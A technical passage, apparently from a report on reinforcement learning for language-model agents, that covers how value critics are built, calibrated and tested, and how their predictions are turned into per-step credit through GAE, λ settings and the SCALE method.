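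Xi and colleagues tested their critic on WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and TextCraft (where the agent crafts items by Minecraft's recipes). The critic guided a beam search that kept the eight best partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate on WebShop was 76.0% with their critic, 54.5% with a critic trained on copied outcomes and 57.0% with an outcome reward model. On TextCraft, the rates were 56.7%, 44.3% and 43.3%, respectively. On BabyAI, where performance is measured by average reward, their critic scored 89.8 and the copied-outcome critic 89.1.

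Each test set had only 90 to 100 tasks. If the runs are treated as independent, the gap over copied outcomes is about 3.3 standard errors on WebShop and about 1.7 on TextCraft, while on BabyAI it is too small to matter. Removing the progress term lowered results in an ablation, so the gain does not come from the labels alone.

A second experiment compared these labels with labels from fresh continuations. Restarting sixteen times from each step of one attempt per task used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, as collecting sixteen complete attempts. The ratio should be roughly half the number of steps, or between five and six for a twelve-step task. Beam search on WebShop succeeded 70.5% of the time with the restart labels and 76.0% with the labels from complete attempts.

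However, the restart method used hard labels, set to 1 if any of sixteen continuations succeeded. If each continuation has a 0.2 chance of success, such a label averages 0.97. The restart method also drew its prefixes from one attempt per task instead of sixteen. The experiment is good evidence against that labelling scheme, but a fair test of restarts would use the fraction of successes.

### The form of the critic

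Developers usually build the critic by replacing a language model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that returns one number. If the critic is trained with binary cross-entropy, this number is the logit. Carta and colleagues feed the last token's representation into a small network and adapt the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

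Xie and colleagues keep the vocabulary layer instead. They add one token for a positive judgement and one for a negative judgement. A softmax over the model's scores for the two tokens also gives a probability, equal to the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. They chose this form to stay closer to what the model learned in pretraining.

A small critic can also take as input the activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed, as Davidov and colleagues' 10,000-parameter network does. The developer can store the activations once and refit the critic with little compute, but the critic cannot learn new features. If the activations come from the policy, training the policy changes them, so the developer has to refit the critic.

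SCALE uses one critic with two output heads, one for the return and one for success. Sharing the model means the second head adds little compute. The heads estimate different quantities if the reward includes partial credit or penalties for extra steps. If the only reward is an undiscounted 0 or 1, both estimate the probability of success. In that case, a large gap between their estimates suggests a training problem, but agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the heads share most of their weights.

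### Critics that write out an estimate

All of these critics produce a number in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this is often too little computation. Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed may require many sequential steps of reasoning, and a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in one pass. Their critic writes out its reasoning first and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which they divide by ten.

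They compared the two kinds of critic on a fixed policy that solves mathematics problems, using models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and ten random seeds per size. The ordinary critics, trained with squared error, did not improve reliably with size, and their accuracy varied widely between seeds. The written critics had lower error at every size and improved as model size increased.

The written critics were also better than the ordinary ones at choosing among alternative next segments of a solution. With two candidates, the written critic picked the better one 71% of the time and the ordinary critic 60%. With eight, the figures were 33% and 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On science questions, which neither critic had trained on, the written critic's mean squared error was 0.030 and the ordinary critic's was 0.058.

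Much of the critic's accuracy depends on training it for the specific policy. OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted without such training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 may well assess the mathematics better, but it has little information about how often a much weaker model will recover from a given position. Shan and colleagues also included the policy's size and recent average reward in the critic's prompt, which lowered the error from 0.058 to 0.051. Updating that average as the policy improves gives the critic some information about the change before its weights have adjusted.

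The policy improved less. After training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the written critic, 50.4% with an ordinary one and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with the written critic took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO, so the result does not show that this critic would do better given the same amount of computation. An agent's critic would also have to read much longer prefixes, including tool outputs and web pages, and write a new assessment at each step.

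The written critic is trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − v)², where v is the predicted value and R is the outcome, so it again minimizes squared error. With cross-entropy instead, a score of 0 on an attempt that succeeds, or 10 on one that fails, would give an infinite loss, so the lowest and highest scores would have to stand for something like 0.02 and 0.98.

### Giving the critic hidden information

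Because the critic is often needed only during training, it can receive information that the policy has to work without, such as a reference solution or a simulated customer's instructions.

At the airline desk, this would remove some of the luck from the credit for an action. Suppose the hidden instructions reveal which customers will accept the offer to rebook. A critic with those instructions can predict 0.7 for the willing customers and 0.3 for the hesitant ones before they reply. The reply then no longer makes the same offer look better or worse. Averaging the critic's predictions over the customers consistent with a prefix gives back the ordinary value:

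V(h) = average of V(h, c) over the hidden information c, given h

When a critic that has the answer judges single actions, it will give a high score to a correct guess at a missing detail, although guessing is a bad habit when most guesses are wrong. Over many tasks, the wrong guesses lower the average score for guessing, but with few tasks the policy may learn the lucky guesses.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a critic that has information hidden from the agent, which writes Python functions. The agent gets an incomplete description and can ask a simulated colleague for details in at most ten exchanges. Ten hidden tests determine success. The critic also sees the reference code. It learns from pairs of attempts with a Bradley–Terry loss, and its score for an action is the average change in the log-probability of the action's tokens relative to the original model.

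The trained policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 40.4% of test tasks. Success fell to 31.2% when the critic's input did not include the reference code, below the 34.4% of a method that compared whole attempts and used no critic. Success was 36.2% when the critic had the reference code but used a new numerical head instead of the log-probability score.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the kind of critic this report covers. It has a classification head, trained with a binary classification loss, that predicts success from the conversation and the reference code. When they used it to choose among several candidate actions at each turn, success rose less with the number of candidates than it did with the pairwise critic. The two critics differ in both loss and output layer, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. The separate result for the numerical head, which kept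 the pairwise loss, suggests that the output layer accounts for at least part of the gap.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Hidden information is an optional part of Best Practice Critic Optimization, the recipe from the experiments on bounded predictions in the previous section. Qi and colleagues developed the recipe by changing one component of PPO at a time on their set of 1,460 solvable problems. All of the recipe's critics use squared error.

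The training reward collapsed with standard PPO but stayed stable with DPPO, a variant that limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. Training became unstable again when the advantages included some of the critic's predictions (λ = 0.99) instead of relying on the final outcome alone (λ = 1). Qi and colleagues kept λ = 0.99, which exposes errors in the critic, to test two changes to the critic. Bounding its predictions and training it on final outcomes (Monte Carlo targets) both helped.

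A critic with a sigmoid output, trained with cross-entropy on copied outcomes, already has both properties. The ablations therefore support two features of the design but do not test its loss.

The next change was to remove a common step in PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. As the policy approaches perfect success, true advantages shrink towards zero, and rescaling turns the remaining estimation errors into large updates. Removing the step left training reward about the same and improved accuracy on held-out competition problems.

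Qi and colleagues then gave the critic the reference answer. On the small problem set, the policy learned faster, but its held-out accuracy peaked and declined sooner. On about 40,000 problems, the reference answer improved both the critic and the policy's held-out accuracy. Full solutions also helped a little, though only 7,300 problems had one. In another test, a language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

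In the main comparison, each method generated the same number of answers per iteration. The recipe generated one answer per problem, while a GRPO-like method generated sixteen per problem on fewer problems. The recipe did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. It also beat a strong critic-based baseline that already used final outcomes as targets but had unbounded predictions and rescaled advantages. Adding advantage rescaling back to the recipe made only a modest difference on the larger problem set.

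Counting answers leaves out the time and memory needed to train the critic. The tasks also involve no tools or changing environment, so the argument for using the recipe with agents depends on the training problems being similar.

### A checklist for fitting the critic

- Split the data by task, so that all attempts at a task fall on the same side. With a random split by step, the critic can pass the test by recognising an attempt and recalling its outcome. Tasks generated from one template should also stay together.
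- Reserve some test prefixes for fresh continuations, even if the training labels are copied outcomes. A few hundred prefixes with soft labels give a much clearer check than thousands of single outcomes.
- Include tasks that the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If every attempt at a task ends the same way, the critic can predict the outcome from the task description and learns little about individual actions.
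- Record any extra weight given to successes to balance the classes, and divide the predicted odds by the same factor afterwards.
- Train the critic before the policy starts to rely on it, and stop when its error on held-out tasks levels off. Qi and colleagues gave the critic 15 iterations of warm-up in their larger runs but found no benefit on the small problem set.
- Refit on recent attempts as the policy changes. Carta and colleagues do this throughout training, and Qi and colleagues cite SAO, a method that gives its critic extra updates to keep pace with the policy.
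- Before each refit, compare the old critic's average prediction at the start of new attempts with their success rate. With 100 attempts and a success rate near 0.5, a gap of more than 0.1 is unlikely to be chance and means that the critic needs refitting more often.
- Keep collecting some attempts that the critic would advise against. Carta and colleagues give every subgoal a small minimum chance of selection, because a subgoal with a low score would otherwise get no practice and its score could never rise.

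## Testing calibration and the ranking of actions

A critic can be wrong in two ways that matter for policy training. Its probabilities can be off, so that prefixes scored 0.7 lead to success only half the time, or it can score a worse action above a better one. Developers can test for both by having the agent continue many times from the same prefix and comparing its success rate with the critic's prediction.

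### The test procedure

1. Hold out whole tasks from the critic's training data, and have the current policy attempt each one several times.
2. Pick a few hundred prefixes from these attempts. Take only one or two per attempt, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text.
3. Record the critic's predictions before it trains on any of this data.
4. To test calibration, run K fresh continuations from each prefix and compute the fraction of successes.
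5. To test ranking, sample several different actions at some of the prefixes and run K continuations after each action.

Recording the critic's predictions before it trains on a batch matters in PPO, because the critic is often trained on each batch several times. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a benchmark of value estimates for language models, therefore evaluates PPO critics separately on data they have not seen and on data they have already trained on. Its reference values come from 20 continuations per state.

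The continuations take most of the compute. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studies agents that repair computer networks. Resuming one such agent at every turn of 30 recorded runs would take 114,520 episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

A smaller test in the same study, with 544 continuations, had a different problem. Every harmful action got a score of zero because the outcome was nearly settled by the time the agent took it. If a policy almost always fails from a prefix, its actions there barely differ in value, so the critic has little basis for ranking them. The test set, like the training set, therefore needs prefixes from which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

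### Measuring calibration

Suppose a developer has 100 held-out prefixes with one continuation each, and sorts them into three bins by predicted probability:

| Bin | Prefixes | Average prediction | Observed success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| High | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's observed success against its average prediction. The points of a calibrated critic lie on the diagonal. In this example, the low and high bins fall below it because the critic is too optimistic there.

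*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the prefixes: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. Small bins inflate it. In a bin of 20 prefixes with one outcome each and a true success probability of 0.5, even a perfect critic would show an average gap of about 0.09 by chance.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, the same squared error that most PPO critics minimise. Even predicting the true success probability μ exactly gives an average score of μ(1 − μ), because each outcome is either 0 or 1. At μ = 0.7, this minimum is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

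Some studies compare predictions with the success fraction over K continuations instead of a single outcome. This divides the lowest possible Brier score by K, so at μ = 0.5 and K = 8 it falls from 0.25 to 0.031. A score of 0.08 can therefore be good in a study that uses single outcomes but mediocre in one that uses success fractions.

*Explained variance* is 1 − Var(R − p)/Var(R), where R is the outcome and p the prediction. If half the attempts succeed, Var(R) is 0.25, so errors R − p with a variance of 0.20 give an explained variance of 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.2. Adding 0.1 to every prediction would not change the explained variance, but it would raise an unbiased critic's Brier score by 0.01.

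### High scores without information about actions

A critic can do well on all of these measures without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Suppose half of all attempts are at an easy task with a success rate of 0.9, and half at a hard task with a success rate of 0.1. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. A critic that identifies the task and always predicts that task's average success rate scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is 64% lower. Its explained variance is 0.64 and its ECE is zero.

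This critic gives the same score to every action and every prefix within a task, so it contributes nothing to credit assignment. SCALE's reliability weight is the product of one term based on the Brier score and another based on explained variance. For this critic, the weight would still be 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 out of a possible 1.

Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), has the same weakness. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. In the example, it is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.90, while random scores would give 0.5 on average.

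A critic can also score well by tracking the number of steps, because long attempts often fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state at each step how confident they were of eventual success. On recorded attempts, the stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.681 in ALFWorld and 0.722 in TextWorld, another text game. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787 and 0.855.

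Hathidara addresses this with within-task AUROC, which compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and so removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. A stricter version also requires the compared steps to have the same step number. For the Brier score, a developer can similarly use each held-out task's own success rate as the baseline. In the two-task example, the critic would then need a score below 0.09 to beat this baseline.

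Even comparisons within a single task usually involve prefixes with different histories. Training requires identifying the best of several actions from the same prefix, and the only direct way to test whether a value model can do this is to run repeated continuations after each action.

### The cost of ranking two actions

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of action pairs from the same prefix that the critic puts in the right order. Suppose three actions have true success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the critic scores them 0.50, 0.55 and 0.20. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 67%.

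The true success rates are unknown, and estimating them takes many continuations. If two actions both succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is √(2 × 0.25/n), where n is the number of continuations per action. For a true difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05, so n = 0.5/0.0025 = 200, or 400 continuations for both actions. A difference of 0.05 would take 800 per action.

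With fewer continuations, the reference ranking is often wrong, which makes the critic look worse than it is. If the true success rates are 0.55 and 0.45 and each action gets three continuations, the better action succeeds more often in only 63% of the pairs that don't tie. A perfect critic's measured accuracy would therefore be 63%.

Evaluating the critic overall takes fewer continuations per pair than determining which action is better in every pair. The developer can run one continuation from each action, subtract the outcome of the critic's less preferred action from that of its preferred one, and average the differences over many pairs. If each action succeeds about half the time, 2,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.016. This takes 4,000 continuations, the same number needed to measure ten pairs with 200 continuations per action. The average estimates the gain in success rate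 from following the critic's preference, so it gives more weight to choices that affect the outcome more.

### PPO critics near and far from the end

Liu and colleagues tested how well standard PPO critics rank actions in ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several actions from each prefix and ran several continuations after each action to measure its return. The critic's score for an action was the immediate reward plus the critic's discounted value prediction for the next prefix. For every pair of actions, they checked whether the critic's scores and the measured returns gave the same order.

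They divided the prefixes into thirds by the number of steps left in the original attempt. Ranking accuracy fell with distance from the end and was close to chance in the farthest third. Explained variance also fell. During training, ranking accuracy improved overall but with setbacks, and the critic's loss fell and later rose.

These critics learned to predict return, PPO's usual target, rather than the probability of success, so the experiment does not test critics trained with binary cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues report that SCALE's critic had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks, but a critic can raise explained variance just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

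Some of the decline with distance may also come from the test itself. Early actions probably affect the outcome less, since the agent has more time to recover, and smaller differences are harder to measure. With eight continuations per action, a perfect critic would score about 98% on pairs of actions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, but only about 60% on pairs with rates of 0.525 and 0.475. A fair comparison needs more continuations for prefixes far from the end of the task.

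An earlier result in mathematics supports the same conclusion. *VinePPO* (2024) found that for most of training, a PPO critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) shows that a critic's measured accuracy depends heavily on the comparison used. At the end of a solution, a PPO critic scored prefixes from successful attempts above those from failed attempts about 78% of the time. When it had to pick the best of several prefixes from attempts at the same problem, its accuracy was only about 15% after adjustment for chance. The paper's own critic reached about 94% and 50% on these two tests.

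A critic with weak average accuracy can still be informative about a few important choices. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a PPO critic on ALFWorld, with three continuations per action. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, which puts the result only about two standard errors above chance.

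The critic was more accurate when its two scores were further apart. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

Gao and colleagues then used the critic to choose actions. At each step, the agent proposed four actions, tried each one in a copy of the environment, and took the one that led to the state with the highest predicted value. Success rose to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most frequently proposed action. When the agent took the most frequent action unless another one finished the task at once, success was 59.5%, so most of the gain came from the critic's scores for states where the task was not yet finished.

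The critic can raise success this much with 57% ranking accuracy because the two actions in many test pairs are almost equally good, while a few choices decide the outcome. The reference values, each estimated from three continuations, are also noisy, which lowers the measured accuracy. Ranking accuracy is therefore more informative when developers break it down by the size of the gap in value between the two actions and also report the average gain from the critic's choices.

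### Overconfidence in mathematics

The most detailed studies of miscalibration use mathematical reasoning, where a model can restart from a partial solution without an environment. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how well existing process reward models predict success. They sampled eight solutions per problem from each of six language models, then eight continuations from every prefix of those solutions.

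The reward models usually overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the main reward model had an ECE of 0.28 for the weakest language model and 0.10 for one of the strongest. On the harder AIME competition problems, its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

Part of the cause is that a process reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution, so it gives the same score whether that model is strong or weak. GPT-5 had the same problem in Shan and colleagues' test.

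Park and colleagues retrained the reward model on success fractions from 500 problems, separately for each language model, using quantile regression instead of cross-entropy. For a quantile β, the loss is β times the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − β times the error when it is too high. At β = 0.1, the loss for overestimating is nine times the loss for underestimating by the same amount, so the model learns an estimate that the true success rate should exceed about 90% of the time. The retrained model predicted the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and the calibration tests used the median.

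| Language model and problems | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is near-perfect, but a critic that always predicted zero would do about as well, because the model solved only 0.4% of the problems in a single attempt.

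If a developer uses the prediction to decide how many solutions to sample, overconfidence leads to too few samples. Getting at least one correct solution with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, where p is the success rate of a single sample. With C = 0.99, a developer who relies on a predicted rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.3 would draw two samples when thirteen are needed.

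In Park and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B drew about one sample per problem when the original scores set the number of samples, and its accuracy was 22.8%. When the retrained model's cautious estimates set the number, accuracy rose to 46.2% using 64% of the 64-sample maximum. Always drawing all 64 samples gave 47.6%.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) predicts the whole distribution of possible success rates instead of a few quantiles. It uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A small network uses the reward model's internal activations to map the model's scores to a distribution of success rates. The predicted quantiles are always in the right order, which isn't guaranteed when quantiles are fitted separately.

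This lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for the authors' own version of quantile regression. However, the MATH500 calibration test included problems from the training set. The AIME problems were all new and harder, and the ECE on them was still large after the repair, between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models.

The method also depends on the quality of the original reward model. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, recalibration worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover useful estimates from an unreliable signal.

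### Calibration in agent tasks

Agents' own confidence is often badly calibrated too. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarised the probabilities that a language model assigned to its own tokens during an attempt in 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps and how stable it was at the start and end. They then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from these features. They tested the method on eight benchmarks. A language model judged most answers, and on a sample it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

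On GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions, the average token probability at the last step had an ECE of 0.382. A calibrator trained on the other seven benchmarks lowered it to 0.118. But the calibrator's AUROC was 0.647, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 always scores. The calibrator therefore lowered the ECE mostly by correcting the general level of confidence, and it was only modestly able to tell successes from failures.

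Zhang and colleagues' calibrator scores complete trajectories, so it cannot assign credit to individual steps as it stands. A developer could compute its features on partial trajectories, but would have to refit and retest it on them.

Hathidara's agents predict success at every step, which is closer to what a step-level critic does. The agent states a confidence c along with each action and receives a reward based on 1 − (c − R)², as Shan and colleagues' written critic does. The policy makes the prediction itself, without a separate critic.

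In live training on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara attributes much of this drop to the agent learning the overall success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long as successful ones. Predicting 0.057 at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

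The results for the first three steps are more informative because attempt length matters less there. Always predicting the overall success rate would give a Brier score of about 0.161. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, so they learned something beyond the overall rate, but not much.

Most of that improvement came from telling tasks apart. Over the first three steps, between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.848–0.897, although only one of the four gains was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585–0.661 afterwards, and no version improved significantly. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

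On TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Results from the two environments suggest that an agent can learn to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but that better calibration does not guarantee that it will.

The AC2 method in *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) runs a related check during policy training. Before relying on the critic's scores, it compares the critic's prediction on each problem with the average reward of several continuations. Because AC2 checks each problem separately, a critic cannot pass just by being right on average across easy and hard problems, but it could still pass while ranking the actions within each problem badly.

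### How recalibration changes credit

A developer can correct a critic's calibration simply by passing all its scores through one increasing function fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by the same constant. If the critic scores actions directly, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so it does not help a developer who only picks the highest-scoring action.

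Other calibration methods can change the ranking of actions. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can turn small differences in score into ties. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed success rate in its bin, so noise can give a bin of higher scores a lower value than a bin of lower scores. Methods that also take the prefix or the critic's activations as input, such as those of Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, can correct two equal scores by different amounts.

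Training that uses differences in predicted success is more sensitive. Suppose three actions lead to prefixes that the critic scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but the true success probabilities are the squares of these scores: 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. If the policy chooses each action a third of the time, the results are:

| Action | Original score | Original advantage | Corrected score | Corrected advantage |
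|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.33 | 0.81 | +0.41 |
| B | 0.60 | +0.03 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.04 | −0.36 |

The corrected scores rank the actions in the same order, but the advantage of action B changes sign, so policy training would make B slightly less likely instead of slightly more likely.

If the environment's response is uncertain, correcting the scores of prefixes can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose one action always leads to a prefix scored 0.6, while another leads to prefixes scored 0.9 and 0.2 with equal probability. The original averages are 0.60 and 0.55, so the first action looks better. After correction, the averages are 0.36 and 0.425, and the second action is better. A developer should therefore correct the score of each possible next prefix before averaging.

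In the two-task example, the critic gives every action within a task the same score, so any correction based on the score alone still gives those actions equal scores. To distinguish them, the developer would have to retrain the critic or give it information that it lacks.

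## Turning changes in predicted success into credit for each step

Suppose a critic scores a prefix 0.40 before an action and 0.55 after the environment responds. The simplest approach is to credit the action with the 0.15 increase, which policy training can use as the action's advantage. A decrease in predicted success gives a negative advantage.

This kind of credit depends almost entirely on the critic, while GRPO's credit depends only on the outcome. Many critic-based methods mix the two in proportions set by a parameter called λ.

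### Generalised advantage estimation

Let pₜ be the critic's prediction just before step t of an attempt with T steps. After the last step, the outcome R takes the place of a prediction, so p_{T+1} = R. The one-step difference is

δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

The general formula, δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ), also allows for a reward at each step and a discount factor. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, it reduces to the difference above.

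Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked with simulated robots that learned to walk. Their estimator, known as GAE, adds up the differences from step t onwards with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t)δ_T

At λ = 0, only the one-step difference remains. At λ = 1, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

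(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + … + (R − p_T) = R − pₜ

When λ is between 0 and 1, a step's credit is a weighted average of the later predictions and the outcome, minus the current prediction. The prediction j steps ahead has weight (1 − λ)λ^(j−1), and the outcome has weight λ^(T−t).

At λ = 1, the critic supplies only a baseline, the number that training subtracts from the outcome. A wrong baseline adds noise but does not bias the update. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so

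Σ π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) = ∇ Σ π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

Any number that depends only on the prefix therefore doesn't change the average update. When λ is below 1, the credit also includes later predictions, which depend on the action, so their errors can bias the average update.

### One attempt under three settings

Consider an attempt with four steps. The critic predicts 0.40, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.70 before the steps, and the attempt succeeds.

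| Step | Before | After | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.5 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.25 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The credits are easiest to compute backward from the last step. For λ = 0.5, step 4 gets 0.30, step 3 gets 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, step 2 gets −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.025, and step 1 gets 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.1625.

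The credit for step 2 changes sign at λ ≈ 0.46. Training discourages the action below that value because predicted success fell, and encourages it above that value because the attempt succeeded anyway.

If the critic is exact, the two extremes give the same average credit. Of all attempts that reach the prefix after step 2, 30% succeed. With λ = 1, step 2 gets 1 − 0.55 = +0.45 in the successful attempts and 0 − 0.55 = −0.55 in the rest, which averages −0.25, the same as the one-step difference. The one-step difference is −0.25 in every attempt, while the λ = 1 credits have a standard deviation of 0.46, so it takes about 14 attempts through this prefix for their average to be two standard errors from zero.

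Suppose the critic is wrong and the true probability of success after step 2 is 0.60, so the action raised it by 0.05. With λ = 1, the average credit is 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.05, which is correct. With λ = 0, it is still −0.25, however many attempts the developer collects.

### Choosing λ

Lowering the discount factor γ also reduces noise, but Schulman and colleagues point out that γ < 1 biases the update even if the critic is perfect, whereas λ < 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. In their experiments, the best λ was accordingly much lower than the best γ.

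A fixed λ gives the critic more influence in longer tasks. At λ = 0.95, the outcome's weight in the first step's credit is 0.95¹¹ = 0.57 in a twelve-step task and 0.95⁶³ = 0.04 in a 64-step task. Liu and colleagues also found that PPO critics were worst at ranking actions at the first step of a long task.

One remedy is to increase λ with the attempt's length H, setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH). The outcome's weight at the first step is then about e^(−1/α) for all long attempts. This weight is 0.51 for α = 1.5, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and almost zero for α = 0.1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, using critics fitted by squared error.

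They describe each method by how well its average update points in the right direction and how noisy a single attempt's update is. If c is the cosine between the average update and the true gradient, and ν is the noise relative to the size of the average update, then a batch of B attempts gives an expected cosine of roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic-based method has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts, the critic-based method has the higher cosine, 0.46 compared with 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, GRPO has the higher cosine, 0.95 compared with 0.79. Their cosines are equal at about 1,200 attempts.

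The training runs mostly followed this pattern. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts when training a 4-billion-parameter agent that ran terminal commands for up to 64 turns. At 2,048 attempts, the methods were within 0.6 points. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the PPO variant with α = 0.1 from 1,024 attempts onwards, but only matched the variants that gave the outcome more weight. The terminal result comes from one training run per setting, and its critics also took the hidden tests as input.

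In simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tried PPO with λ = 1. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.004 of those for α = 1.5 at every batch size. At least in those tasks, a developer could use the critic only as a baseline and still get nearly all the benefit of using it lightly.

### SCALE

SCALE keeps the ordinary PPO advantage, which comes from its critic's return head, and adds a second one from the success head, the one trained with binary cross-entropy. Each round of training has the following steps:

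1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks.
2. Before the critic trains on the batch, the program stores both heads' predictions for every prefix.
3. It computes a reliability weight c between 0 and 1 from the stored success predictions and the outcomes.
4. For every step, it computes the usual return advantage, A^V, and a success advantage, A^S, by applying GAE to the success predictions without a discount factor. Liu and colleagues call the latter Success-GAE.
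5. It combines the two as A = A^V + βcA^S, where β is a fixed coefficient, and gives the result to every token of the action.
6. It trains both heads of the critic, then updates the policy with the standard PPO loss for each token.

If the success head is unreliable, c is near zero and the update is ordinary PPO.

An appendix to the paper bounds the harm from a wrong critic. If every prediction is within ε of the true probability, and an action is H steps from the end, counting itself, the average success advantage can be off by at most (1 − λ^(H−1))ε as a measure of that action's value. With λ = 0.95, H = 12 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.043, so two actions whose success probabilities differ by more than 0.086 will be ranked correctly on average. With λ = 0, the difference would have to exceed 0.2. The bound requires a small error at every prefix, which a low average error does not guarantee.

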